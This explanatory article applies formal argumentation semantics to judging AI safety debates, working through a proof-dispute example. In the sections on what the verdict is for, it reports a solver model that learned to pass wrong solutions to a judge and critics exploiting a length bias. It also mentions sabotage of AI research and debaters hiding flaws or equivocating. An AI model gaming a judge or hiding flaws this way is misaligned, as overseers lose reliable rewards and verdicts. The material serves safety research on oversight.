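# Argumentation semantics as rules for deciding who wins an AI debate

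## The record of an AI debate and the question of who won

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer alone. Two AI systems argue about an answer, each looks for errors in the other's arguments, and a judge who knows less than either picks a winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method and left the choice of winner to a person given a short instruction in plain English. Formal argumentation theory, an older field of AI research, treats the same kind of decision mathematically. *Thirteen Challenges in Formal and Computational Argumentation* (Yu, van der Torre and Markovich) describes the field as concerned with representing, managing and sometimes resolving conflicts. Its best-known tool is a graph in which arrows show which claims attack which. An acceptability semantics is a rule that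 computes from those arrows which claims to accept. Such a rule can decide who won an AI debate once someone has drawn the debate's graph and chosen which rule to apply.

### The debate game

The simplest version of the game has five steps:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
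4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements and decides which agent wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: each agent maximises its probability of winning, and whatever one gains the other loses.

The judge might be told, "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debates are used for training, after which the system can state its answer without a debate. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. Irving and colleagues regard this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

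"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange follows a single line of argument and leaves out most of what bears on the choice, such as the beaches, the season and other destinations like Hawaii. An agent that switches to a new argument halfway admits defeat. The full reason for the right answer is the tree of all possible points and counterpoints, which is too large to show to anyone. But if both agents are strong, the one path they pick is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can see who won a game between two Go professionals without being able to evaluate their moves.

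A result from complexity theory makes the comparison more exact. Replace the human judge with a fast algorithm $H$ that outputs 1 if Alice has won and 0 if Bob has. In a debate of two moves about a question $q$, Alice can force a win exactly when

$$\exists x\, \forall y\;\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

that is, when she has a statement $x$ to which Bob has no winning reply $y$. Every further move adds a quantifier. If the number of moves may grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Yet $H$ only ever inspects one finished sequence of moves. The theorem assumes flawless debaters, and its inventors offer it as an analogy rather than a forecast.

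Irving and colleagues also imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never seen. Alice claims that the proof is wrong and that Lemma 23.8 is the first mistake. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition, and they continue until they disagree about only one inference, which the judge can check. Alice cannot keep rejecting one statement after another, because she committed at the start to where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, and they do not claim to know whether people can reliably check inferences full of words they do not understand.

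### What the verdict is for

In reinforcement learning, a system shifts toward whatever behaviour earns reward, and in debate the reward is the judge's decision. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) built a working version at Google DeepMind, described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model issues the reward instead of a person. A Gemini model both solves a mathematics problem and criticises the solution. A weaker model then votes eight times on whether the solver should win. If six votes go to the solver, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

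Without the critic, the solver soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, a form of reward hacking, which is the exploitation of systematic errors in the reward. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy on held-out problems was slightly higher, at 74.7% against 72.6%. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew longer and longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. A limit of 150 words restored the balance. Debaters have an incentive to find any errors in the rule for picking winners.

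The verdict carries even more weight in a plan from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. There Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline how a developer might argue that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company will not sabotage that research. Their argument needs four things to hold:

- Training has brought the agent close to optimal play in the debate game.
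- An agent that plays close to optimally gives correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases.
- The error rate does not drift once the agent is at work, because debates go on judging its answers and retraining it.
- The setting tolerates the errors that remain.

A rule for choosing winners affects whether good play leads to correct answers. To argue that it does, Buhl and colleagues imagine a process, far too large to run in practice, that expands every argument and counterargument and has a judge rule on every path. A real debate follows one branch, and the judge rules only on the end of it. Their approach works only if the real debate gives nearly the same results as the full expansion. One known obstacle is the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can locate with feasible effort. Full expansion would expose the flaw, but a single branch may not. Buhl and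 colleagues conclude that the case they sketch is not strong with current techniques.

Debate does not help all judges equally, and style can sway their verdicts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report that reading a debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while weaker language models showed no comparable gain in most settings and sometimes got worse. In a study with 369 participants, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward one side by changing that side's style of argument while keeping the evidence in the story the same. A rule whose only input is a graph of attacks would not be affected by style, but style could still influence the person or model that draws the graph.

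### From transcript to attack graph

The graph goes back to *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995). The paper defines an argumentation framework as a pair $(AR, attacks)$, where $AR$ is a set of arguments and $attacks \subseteq AR \times AR$ is a relation between them. An *argument* is a node of the record that other arguments can attack and an adjudicator can accept. An *attack* is a directed relation, and if $x$ attacks $y$, then accepting $x$ counts against $y$. The literature calls the pair an abstract argumentation framework, or *attack graph* for short.

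Dung's example is a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. One says that his government cannot negotiate because the other government does not recognise it. The other answers that the lack of recognition is mutual. The first then calls the other government a terrorist government. Dung writes $i_1$ and $i_2$ for the first speaker's two arguments and $a$ for the second speaker's reply. In his model, $i_1$ and $a$ attack each other, since each blames the opposite side, and $i_2$ attacks $a$.

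The vacation debate can be put in the same form. Bali attacks Alaska, the passport problem attacks Bali, and the expedited service attacks the passport problem. The transcript does not settle whether Alaska should also attack Bali. One could draw that arrow because nobody can spend the same week in both places, or leave it out because Alice gave no reason against Bali when she named Alaska.

Many debates have a simpler structure than Dung's quarrel. The debaters dispute one answer, the *root claim*, and its status decides the debate. The *proponent* defends it and the *opponent* attacks it. If every argument except the root claim attacks exactly one other argument, and no chain of attacks leads back to where it began, the attack graph is a *debate tree*. A *line of debate* is a single path through the tree that begins at the root claim and continues with an objection, a reply to the objection,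 and so on. The 2018 protocol records one line of debate, while the exhaustive process that Buhl and colleagues imagine would record the whole tree. Many real transcripts contain more than one line but less than the whole tree.

Dung's paper became influential because he proposed computing which arguments are acceptable from the graph of attacks alone, without using the arguments' content. Very roughly, an argument is acceptable if the accepted arguments include an answer to every attack on it.

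### A dispute about a proof

Consider a small debate about a mathematical proof. The opponent raises two objections, and the debaters pursue both.

| Argument | Debater | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ | Proponent | The proof is correct. | nothing (root claim) |
| $a$ | Opponent | Lemma 2 fails at $n = 1$. | $r$ |
| $b$ | Proponent | The theorem assumes $n$ is at least 2. | $a$ |
| $c$ | Opponent | Step 5 may divide by zero. | $r$ |
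| $d$ | Proponent | Step 4 shows the divisor is positive. | $c$ |
| $e$ | Opponent | Step 4 relies on step 5. | $d$ |

The point of $e$ is circularity: if step 4 depends on step 5, the proponent cannot use it to rescue step 5. As a formal object the debate is

$$AR=\{r,a,b,c,d,e\},\qquad attacks=\{(a,r),(b,a),(c,r),(d,c),(e,d)\}.$$

The record is a debate tree with two lines: $r, a, b$, which concerns the lemma, and $r, c, d, e$, which concerns the division. Strict 2018 rules would not produce this record, since the opponent would have to stay with one objection. It can arise if the rules let the opponent raise a second objection, or if someone merges the transcripts of two debates about the same proof.

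Counting does not settle who won, because each debater made three claims and had the last word in one of the two lines. The explicit rule is meant to replace any hunch a reader has, so the answer has to be computed from the five attacks.

Any such computation leaves out a good deal, most importantly whether the claims are true. If $r$ survives, it follows only that the record contains an adequate defence against the objections in it. If step 9 contains a mistake that the opponent missed, the graph has no node for it. A sound proof can also lose because the proponent did not know how to answer a bad objection. A retrospective published 25 years after Dung's paper and repeating its title, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, distinguishes accepting from believing for a similar reason. For example, a person may accept the ruling of a supreme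 court without believing it.

The result also does not depend on what the six sentences say. If they were all about vaccines and the arrows stayed the same, the result would be the same. One rule can therefore serve every subject, but it cannot detect the error in $d$ if step 4 concerns a different divisor from step 5. Somebody has to notice the error and either add an objection or delete an arrow. Buhl and colleagues worry about a related trick, in which a debater uses one term with different meanings in different branches so that each branch looks fine in isolation.

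The plain graph also doesn't record how strong an argument is. Argument $a$ contains a definite counterexample and $c$ only a possibility ("may divide by zero"), but each becomes one arrow into $r$. Support, which is common in proofs, is missing too. Step 5 helps support the proof, but the graph can express this only through attacks. Later researchers added support, preferences, weights and probabilities to Dung's framework, and Yu and colleagues still list extending it to dialogue and to the balancing of reasons among the field's open challenges.

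### The adjudicator's choices

Before anyone can compute a winner, an adjudicator has to decide which arguments attack which, because transcripts don't mark the attacks. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) took debates with annotated relations, deleted every attack and support link, and gave language models the arguments in chronological order, so the models had to infer the structure. A graph inferred this way can look nothing like a tree. In *GRASP* (2026), a judge model rated how strongly the arguments in four debates attacked one another, and the resulting graphs were moderately dense, with some attacks running in both directions. The proof debate, by comparison, has 5 of 30 possible attacks.

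Someone must also decide which attacks count. The diagrams in *GRASP* include an arrow only where the rated strength exceeds 0.6, and a different threshold would give a different diagram. In the proof debate, an adjudicator who thinks "may divide by zero" is too vague to count against a proof could remove the arrow from $c$ to $r$, and the arguments about the division would no longer matter.

Once the arrows are in place, the adjudicator needs a *labelling*, which marks each argument as in (accepted), out (rejected) or undecided. A semantics specifies which labellings are permissible. *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, a handbook chapter by Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, reviews eleven semantics.

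Some labellings leave the root claim undecided. Training still requires an immediate reward for both debaters, so the adjudicator must decide in advance who loses in that case or how to split the reward. But Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward an agent that admits ignorance and argues successfully that the ignorance is justified, so "undecided" may itself be the right answer to defend.

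Finally, the adjudicator must decide when to stop. In the 2018 protocol, a debate can end when an agent resigns because it sees no statement that would still change the judge's mind, but a limit on the number of statements may end it sooner. The proof debate stops after $e$, and the adjudicator can't tell from the six arguments on record whether the proponent had no reply to the charge of circularity or had one and ran out of turns.

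## Computing which claims survive

Suppose the adjudicator has to judge the proof debate with its current six arguments and five attacks. Roughly, an argument is acceptable if the accepted arguments answer every attack on it. This doesn't yet produce a verdict, because it defines acceptance in terms of other accepted arguments. Dung avoided this circularity by starting with sets of arguments. He first defined which sets have no attacks between their members and answer attacks from outside, then gave several rules for choosing among those sets.

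### Sets that defend themselves

A set $S$ of arguments is *conflict-free* if no argument in $S$ attacks an argument in $S$. The set *defends* an argument $x$ if, for every argument $y$ that attacks $x$, some argument in $S$ attacks $y$. If nothing attacks $x$, every set defends it, even the empty set. A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its own members.

In the proof debate, $a$ and $c$ attack the root claim $r$, $b$ attacks $a$, $d$ attacks $c$, and $e$ attacks $d$. The proponent's claims $\{r,b,d\}$ and the opponent's claims $\{a,c,e\}$ are both conflict-free sets, since neither debater attacked their own claims. Neither set is admissible, because the proponent's leaves $d$ undefended against $e$ and the opponent's leaves $a$ undefended against $b$.

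The admissible sets are $\emptyset$, $\{b\}$, $\{e\}$, $\{b,e\}$, $\{c,e\}$ and $\{b,c,e\}$. None of them contains the root claim $r$. A set needs $d$ to defend $r$ against $c$, and it needs an attacker of $e$ to defend $d$, but the record contains no attacker of $e$. The largest admissible set, $\{b,c,e\}$, contains claims from both debaters, so an adjudicator can agree with the proponent about the lemma and still uphold the objection about division.

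Conflict-freeness alone would be a poor rule. Baroni and colleagues describe a "naive" semantics that accepts as many arguments as possible without accepting any that conflict. It ignores the direction of the attacks, so in the proof debate it allows both $\{r,b,d\}$ and $\{a,c,e\}$, and each debater could claim victory.

Dung's *characteristic function* $F$ takes a set of arguments and returns everything the set defends:

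$$F(S)=\{x\in AR : S \text{ defends } x\}.$$

A conflict-free set is admissible exactly when $S\subseteq F(S)$. It is a *complete extension* when $S=F(S)$, meaning it contains exactly the arguments it defends. The empty set is admissible in the proof debate but not complete, because $F(\emptyset)=\{b,e\}$. Dung compares a complete extension to the beliefs of a confident reasoner who believes everything he can defend.

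### The same theory with three labels

Caminada, in *On the Issue of Reinstatement in Argumentation*, put the theory in a form that is easier to apply by hand. Every argument receives one of the labels in, out and undecided, subject to two conditions:

- An argument is in if and only if all its attackers are out.
- An argument is out if and only if at least one of its attackers is in.

It follows that an argument is undecided when none of its attackers is in but at least one is undecided. A labelling that satisfies both conditions at every argument is a *complete labelling*. Caminada proved that complete labellings and complete extensions match one to one. The arguments labelled in form the extension. In the other direction, the members of the extension are labelled in, everything they attack is labelled out, and the rest are labelled undecided.

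The labels suit an adjudicator better than the bare extension because they also show whether $r$ is missing due to an attack by an accepted argument or due to an unresolved dispute.

Wu and Caminada (2010) explain in *A Labelling-Based Justification Status of Arguments* that a reasonable labelling needs grounds for each acceptance, rejection and abstention. An adjudicator therefore cannot label an argument "undecided" just because they feel unsure. Nothing attacks $b$, so the condition that all its attackers are out holds trivially, and $b$ has to be in. An adjudicator who doubts that the theorem assumes $n\ge 2$ must add that doubt to the graph as an attack on $b$.

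### Complete, grounded, preferred and stable

An attack graph may have several complete labellings. The four classical semantics differ in which of them they allow.

| Semantics | Complete labellings it allows | How many exist in a finite graph |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | all of them | at least one |
| Grounded | the one with the fewest arguments in | exactly one |
| Preferred | those with as many arguments in as possible | at least one |
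| Stable | those with no undecided argument | possibly none |

"Fewest" and "as many as possible" refer to set inclusion, not totals. A complete labelling is preferred if no other complete labelling accepts all the same arguments and some more. Two preferred labellings can accept different numbers of arguments, and the one that accepts more has no priority.

Caminada also showed that maximising the arguments that are in gives the same labellings as maximising those that are out, because among complete labellings the two sets grow together. For the same reason, the grounded labelling has the fewest arguments in, the fewest out and the most undecided.

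Preferred labellings always exist because of Dung's Fundamental Lemma. If $S$ is admissible and defends $x$, then $S\cup\{x\}$ is admissible too. This could fail only if $x$ conflicted with $S$. Suppose some $y$ in $S$ attacks $x$. Since $S$ defends $x$, some member of $S$ attacks $y$, so $S$ is not conflict-free, which contradicts its admissibility. Suppose instead that $x$ attacks some $y$ in $S$. Since $S$ defends $y$, some member of $S$ attacks $x$, which is the first case again.

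One can therefore start from the empty set, which is always admissible, and enlarge it until no larger admissible set contains it. The result is a preferred extension. It must contain every argument it defends, since otherwise the lemma would allow another addition, so every preferred extension is complete.

Every stable extension is preferred in turn. It attacks every argument outside itself, so adding any of them would create a conflict. The converse fails. Caminada gives a graph in which two arguments, here called $p$ and $q$, attack each other, and $q$ also attacks one member of a ring of three arguments, each of which attacks the next. Accepting $q$ rejects that member and settles the other two. Accepting $p$ rejects $q$ and leaves the whole ring undecided. Both outcomes are preferred, but only the one with $q$ is stable. (Semi-stable semantics, which keeps the undecided set as small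 as possible, also allows only that one.)

Sometimes no stable labelling exists. If an argument attacks itself and has no other attacker, it can't be in, because its attacker (itself) would have to be out, and it can't be out, because its attacker would have to be in. Wu and Caminada compare this to the liar paradox and conclude that the argument must be undecided. If someone added such an argument to the proof debate, with no arrows to or from the other six, those six would keep their labels under grounded and preferred semantics. Stable semantics would allow no labelling, so there would be no verdict on the proof.

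Dung argued that a graph with no stable extension can represent a situation correctly, and that the trouble then lies in the situation itself. Many researchers in logic programming instead took a missing stable solution as a sign of a mistake in the knowledge base. In one of Dung's examples, a man and a woman love each other, while among three other people the first loves the second, the second loves the third and the third loves the first. Each possible marriage is an argument, and one marriage attacks another if a person in both would rather be in the first. No arrangement for the three is stable, so the graph has no stable extension. Its one preferred extension contains only the marriage of the couple who love each other.

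### Computing the grounded labelling

The grounded labelling is the easiest to find. Caminada (2008), in *A Gentle Introduction to Argumentation Semantics*, gives the procedure as a short loop:

1. Label in every unlabelled argument whose attackers are all out. In the first round, these are the arguments with no attackers.
2. Label out every unlabelled argument that has an attacker labelled in.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until a round adds no label.
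4. Label everything that remains undecided.

On the proof debate it runs as follows.

| Round | Newly in | Newly out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $b$ and $e$, which have no attackers | $a$, because $b$ is in; $d$, because $e$ is in |
| 2 | $c$, because its only attacker $d$ is out | $r$, because $c$ is in |
| 3 | none | none |

The root claim $r$ is out, so the opponent wins. The opponent's first objection, about the lemma, failed completely, but this doesn't change the result because $r$ would be in only if both $a$ and $c$ were out.

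The procedure never guesses. Each label it assigns follows from the two conditions, so every complete labelling must contain the same label. This is why the grounded extension lies inside every other complete extension. In terms of sets, the procedure applies $F$ over and over, starting from nothing:

$$F(\emptyset)=\{b,e\},\qquad F(\{b,e\})=\{b,c,e\},\qquad F(\{b,c,e\})=\{b,c,e\}.$$

A set that gains arguments still defends everything it defended before, so no round removes an argument. Each round that changes anything labels at least one more argument "in". A debate with $n$ arguments therefore needs at most $n$ such rounds, plus one to confirm that nothing changes.

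Argument $d$ would have removed $c$, but $e$ removes $d$ and so restores $c$. Researchers call this *reinstatement*. Caminada notes that the principle is somewhat controversial, although most researchers regard it as essential to reasoning with arguments that can fail.

An adjudicator can attach numbers to the labels so that someone else can check the verdict. Under a scheme that Baroni and colleagues describe, an argument that is in gets one more than the highest number among its attackers, or 1 if it has none. An argument that is out gets one more than the lowest number among its attackers that are in. In the proof debate, $b$ and $e$ get 1, $a$ and $d$ get 2, $c$ gets 3 and $r$ gets 4. Someone who checks the arguments in increasing order never has to rely on an unchecked label.

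The procedure can continue even when two arguments attack each other. In Dung's example of the two speakers whose countries are at war, the opening argument and the reply attack each other. The charge of terrorism also attacks the reply, and nothing attacks the charge. So the charge is in, the reply is out, and the opening argument is in.

### When $d$ and $e$ attack each other

Now suppose that $d$, the claim that step 4 shows the divisor to be positive, comes with a derivation that does not mention step 5. The adjudicator may then decide that $d$ and $e$, the charge of circularity, count against each other, and add an arrow from $d$ to $e$. The graph is no longer a debate tree, because $d$ and $e$ form a cycle.

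In the first round, only $b$ has no attacker, so $b$ is labelled in and $a$, which it attacks, is labelled out. The second round changes nothing. Arguments $d$ and $e$ each can't be in until the other is out, and the label of $c$ depends on $d$. The root claim $r$ is attacked by $a$, which is out, and by $c$, which has no label yet. The grounded labelling therefore leaves $c$, $d$, $e$ and $r$ undecided.

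The graph has two other complete labellings, and an adjudicator can find them by trying each way of settling the dispute between $d$ and $e$.

| Complete labelling | $r$ | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | $e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute left open | undecided | out | in | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| $d$ accepted | in | out | in | out | in | out |
| $e$ accepted | out | out | in | in | out | in |

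The preferred extensions are $\{r,b,d\}$ and $\{b,c,e\}$. Both are also stable, since neither labelling leaves anything undecided. The proponent wins in one and the opponent in the other. All four semantics gave the same answer in the original debate, as they do on every debate tree, but with one extra arrow the answer depends on which semantics is used.

The numbers show where the preferred labellings decide arguments that the grounded one leaves undecided. If $d$ is in and $e$ is out, $d$ should get one more than $e$, and $e$ should get one more than $d$. No finite numbers satisfy both, so Baroni and colleagues assign infinity. Argument $d$ survives only because it defends itself by attacking $e$, which preferred semantics permits. In the grounded extension, every defence traces back to an unattacked argument.

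The altered debate also shows why the definition of a complete extension has to forbid conflicts between members. Let $S=\{r,b,c,d,e\}$, which is every argument except $a$. This set defends all its members, because $b$ attacks $a$, $d$ attacks $c$ and $e$, and $e$ attacks $d$. It does not defend $a$, since nothing attacks $b$. Hence $F(S)=S$, even though $S$ contains both the proof and $c$, an objection to it. An adjudicator who looked only for solutions of $F(S)=S$ would let both sides win.

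### Accepted in one labelling or in all

Once a semantics allows several labellings, the list of labellings is not yet a decision about any single argument. As Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *An introduction to argumentation semantics*, point out, giving each argument an overall status is a separate step. The two basic standards are these:

- An argument has *skeptical acceptance* if it is in under every labelling that the semantics allows.
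- An argument has *credulous acceptance* if it is in under at least one of them.

Under preferred semantics, $b$ is skeptically accepted in the altered debate. Arguments $r$, $c$, $d$ and $e$ are only credulously accepted, and $a$ is not accepted in either sense. So the proponent wins if one favourable labelling is enough, but fails to establish the proof if every labelling must favour it. The opponent is in a similar position, because $c$, the objection that would defeat the proof, is also only credulously accepted.

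Which arguments meet each standard depends on the semantics. Grounded semantics allows only one labelling, so the two standards coincide, and in the altered debate only $b$ meets them. Under complete semantics, the skeptically accepted arguments are those in the grounded extension, and the credulously accepted arguments are the same as under preferred semantics. Skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics can include arguments outside the grounded extension, because every preferred labelling can label an argument "in" while the grounded labelling leaves it undecided.

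Stable semantics may allow no labelling. Every argument is then trivially labelled "in" by every labelling, even arguments that attack each other. Baroni and colleagues therefore apply the two standards only where the semantics allows at least one labelling.

An adjudicator who needs to judge only the root claim can do so without labelling the whole graph. Caminada describes two games for this. In both, the proponent starts with the claim, the players take turns attacking, and a player with no legal move loses. In the game for the grounded extension, each move must attack the one just before it, and the proponent may not repeat a move. The root claim is in the grounded extension exactly when the proponent can win whatever the opponent does. In the altered debate, the opponent can answer $r$ with $c$. The proponent plays $d$, the opponent plays $e$, and the proponent loses because only $d$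 attacks $e$ and the proponent has already played $d$. So $r$ is not in the grounded extension.

The game for credulous acceptance reverses the restriction. The opponent may attack any of the proponent's earlier claims but may not repeat a move. The proponent must answer the latest attack and may repeat moves, but may not use an argument that the opponent has used. The game again begins $r$, $c$, $d$, $e$, but this time the proponent can play $d$ again. The opponent then attacks the lemma with $a$, the proponent answers with $b$, and the opponent has no new move left. The result on this graph therefore depends on which debater may repeat a point, so a debate protocol that limits repetition may unintentionally favour one side.

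### Mistakes in labelling by hand

An argument survives if all its attackers are out, however many there are, and falls if even one is in. A common mistake is to count attackers instead of checking their labels. In the original proof debate, $r$ has two attackers, each with one reply. The reply $d$ is out, so the objection $c$ stands and $r$ is out. Deleting $e$ from the record changes the label of $r$ to in, although $r$ still has two attackers and the same two replies, so a count would miss the difference.

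An adjudicator who labels from the root downwards, the order in which people read a debate, has to guess, because the label of $r$ depends on $a$ and $c$, which have no labels yet. Suppose the guess is that $r$ is in. Then $a$ and $c$ must be out, which requires $b$ and $d$ to be in, and $d$ can be in only if $e$ is out. But $e$ has no attacker, so it can't be out, and the guess is wrong. An adjudicator who stops reading at $d$ will miss this and declare the wrong winner.

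In the altered debate, the same guess never fails. Starting with $r$ labelled "in" leads to the labelling that accepts $d$, and starting with it labelled "out" leads to the one that accepts $e$. Both labellings satisfy Caminada's conditions at all six arguments, so someone checking the finished labels can't tell that the first guess decided the winner. The grounded procedure avoids this because it starts with the arguments that nothing attacks and assigns only the labels that follow from them.

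## Debate trees without cycles

The altered proof debate has three complete labellings because $d$ and $e$ attack each other. The original debate has only one, as does every finite attack graph without cycles, including every finite debate tree. The four classical semantics therefore always give the same winner on these graphs.

### One labelling with nothing undecided

The theorem is a special case of a result in Dung's 1995 paper. A finite attack graph without cycles has exactly one complete labelling, and that labelling leaves no argument undecided.

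To prove it, start at any argument, step to one of its attackers, then to an attacker of that one, and so on. Without cycles, this walk never visits an argument twice. In a graph with $n$ arguments it therefore ends after at most $n-1$ steps, and it can end only at an argument that nothing attacks. So every argument $x$ has a finite *height*, the number of attacks in the longest chain that leads to it:

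$$h(x)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if nothing attacks } x,\\ 1+\max\{h(y): y \text{ attacks } x\} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the proof debate, $b$ and $e$ have height 0, $a$ and $d$ have height 1, $c$ has height 2 and the root claim $r$ has height 3.

The proof is by induction on height. An argument of height 0 has no attackers, so it must be in. Now take an argument $x$ of height $k>0$, and suppose that every argument of smaller height has only one possible label, either in or out. All attackers of $x$ have smaller height. If one of them is in, $x$ must be out. If all of them are out, $x$ must be in. Hence there is at most one complete labelling, and it leaves no argument undecided. There is also at least one, because labels assigned in this way satisfy Caminada's two conditions at every argument.

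Since there is only one complete labelling, it has both the fewest and the most arguments labelled "in", so it is both grounded and preferred. It is also stable because no argument is undecided. Skeptical and credulous acceptance coincide, and the adjudicator doesn't need a rule for undecided root claims.

The proof doesn't rely on each argument attacking only one other. Young (2020), in *Notes on Abstract Argumentation Theory*, gives a graph of three arguments in which $x$ attacks $y$ and $z$, and $y$ attacks $z$. Argument $x$ both attacks $z$ and helps it by attacking $y$. The theorem still applies, so $x$ is in, and $y$ and $z$ are out.

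A debate has no cycles if every statement attacks only earlier statements, because a chain of attackers then moves forward in time and can't return to its start. The altered debate breaks this pattern, because $d$ attacks $e$, which came later. Restated claims can also break it if the adjudicator merges them with the originals.

### Endless debates

Dung's own condition also covers infinite graphs. He calls an attack graph *well-founded* if it contains no infinite sequence $a_0,a_1,a_2,\ldots$ in which each $a_{i+1}$ attacks $a_i$. Arguments in the sequence can repeat, so a graph with a cycle is not well-founded, because following the cycle forever gives such a sequence. For finite graphs, being well-founded is equivalent to having no cycles, because any such sequence must eventually repeat an argument.

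Induction on finite heights may fail in an infinite graph, but Young spells out a proof that doesn't need them, given here in terms of labels. Suppose the grounded labelling leaves some argument undecided. None of its attackers is in, and they are not all out, so at least one is undecided. That attacker has an undecided attacker for the same reason, and repeating this step gives an infinite chain of attackers, which a well-founded graph cannot contain. So the grounded labelling of a well-founded graph leaves nothing undecided, and all four semantics agree.

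An endless debate can escape the theorem without containing any cycle. Imagine an opponent who responds to every claim by demanding a justification, and a proponent who always supplies one. Let $a_0$ be the root claim, $b_0$ the first demand, $a_1$ the first justification, $b_1$ the demand to justify $a_1$, and so on. For every $i$, $b_i$ attacks $a_i$ and $a_{i+1}$ attacks $b_i$. This graph, which is also one of Young's examples, has three complete labellings:

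- Every argument is undecided. This is the grounded labelling, since there is no unattacked argument from which to start.
- Every $a_i$ is in and every $b_i$ is out, so the proponent wins.
- Every $b_i$ is in and every $a_i$ is out, so the opponent wins.

The last two are both stable. A turn limit makes the record finite, so the theorem applies again, and the root claim is in if the proponent made the last statement and out if the opponent did. Raising the limit by one reverses the verdict, so it never converges as the limit grows.

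The theorem can cover a debate with infinitely many arguments, but only if no chain of attackers is infinite. Suppose the opponent raises infinitely many objections to $r$, each with one unanswered reply. Every reply is in, so every objection is out and $r$ is in.

### When the semantics agree despite a cycle

The four semantics always agree on a graph without cycles, but they can also agree on one with cycles. Dung's quarrel between two speakers contains a cycle, yet its grounded labelling leaves no argument undecided. Baroni and colleagues call a graph *determined* if its grounded extension is also stable, and all four semantics agree exactly when a graph is determined. An adjudicator can test for this by running the grounded procedure and checking that no argument is left undecided.

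Determined graphs can also be identified by their structure. Two arguments belong to the same group if each can reach the other by following attacks. Every group that no outside argument attacks must consist of a single argument that does not attack itself. If the graph passes this test, those arguments are accepted, they and everything they attack are removed, and the test is repeated on what remains. The graph is determined if it passes every round.

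The altered proof debate fails in the first round, because $d$ and $e$ form a group of two that no outside argument attacks. Suppose the proponent now attacks $e$ with $f$, "The proof of step 4 never uses step 5". The cycle between $d$ and $e$ remains, but $f$ is in, so $e$ is out, $d$ is in, $c$ is out and $r$ is in. Under all four semantics, the proponent now wins.

Agreement between only the preferred and stable semantics is a weaker property. The altered debate has it even without $f$, but its two preferred labellings favour different debaters. This agreement is also much harder to test in general. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree*, note that for finite graphs the problem is complete for $\Pi_2^p$, a class that computer scientists believe contains problems harder than any in NP. They therefore look for sufficient conditions that depend on the paths in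 the graph, and these cover more graphs than Dung's.

### The labelling as the solution of a game

The proof by height is a form of *backward induction*, which solves a game by working back from its final positions. In this game, two players take turns moving a shared token, which starts on the root claim $r$, from its current argument to one that attacks it. A player who cannot move loses. The opponent moves first by choosing an objection to $r$, then the proponent chooses a reply, and so on.

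In *On the Structure of Game Provenance and its Applications*, Bowers, Xia and Ludäscher (2024) solve such games by applying two rules repeatedly. A position is lost for the player about to move if there are no moves, or if every move leads to a position won for the other player. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position lost for the other player. When neither rule applies any more, the remaining positions are drawn.

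| Position, for the player about to move | Label of the argument | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| lost | in | every attacker is out, or there are none |
| won | out | at least one attacker is in |
| drawn | undecided | neither player can force a win |

An accepted argument is a lost position for the player about to move, because that player has to attack the argument under the token and loses if every attack fails.

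Ludäscher and Xia (2023), in *Games and Argumentation*, express the correspondence as a pair of logical rules. With "out" in place of their word "defeated", the rules are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{out}(x) &\leftarrow \text{attacks}(y,x),\ \neg\,\text{out}(y),\\ \text{win}(x) &\leftarrow \text{move}(x,y),\ \neg\,\text{win}(y).\end{aligned}$$

An argument is out if it has an attacker that is not out, and a position in a game is won if a move leads to a position that is not won. The first rule becomes the second if "out" is renamed "won" and each attack is replaced by a move from the attacked argument to its attacker. Argumentation theorists had studied the first rule and database theorists the second, but Ludäscher and Xia knew of no earlier paper that discussed both.

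The first rule defines "out" in terms of itself, so it needs an interpretation when the graph has cycles. The well-founded semantics of logic programming, which allows a third truth value, interprets the rule in a way that gives the grounded labelling, while the stable-model semantics gives the stable extensions. The two interpretations agree when the graph has no cycles, as the theorem implies.

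In the original proof debate, the opponent can move from $r$ to $a$ or to $c$. Moving to $a$ loses, because the proponent replies with $b$ and the opponent has no reply. Moving to $c$ wins, because the proponent must play $d$, the opponent plays $e$, and the proponent has no reply. The opponent can therefore win from $r$, so $r$ is out. Bowers and colleagues would call the losing move a *blunder*, because it turns a won position into a lost one. If the rules allowed only one line of debate, an opponent who made this blunder would lose, even though $r$ is out in the full tree.

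On a finite graph without cycles, every game ends, so no game is a draw. In the altered debate, the players can move the token back and forth between $d$ and $e$ forever. Neither player can force a win from $r$, so the grounded labelling leaves $r$ undecided.

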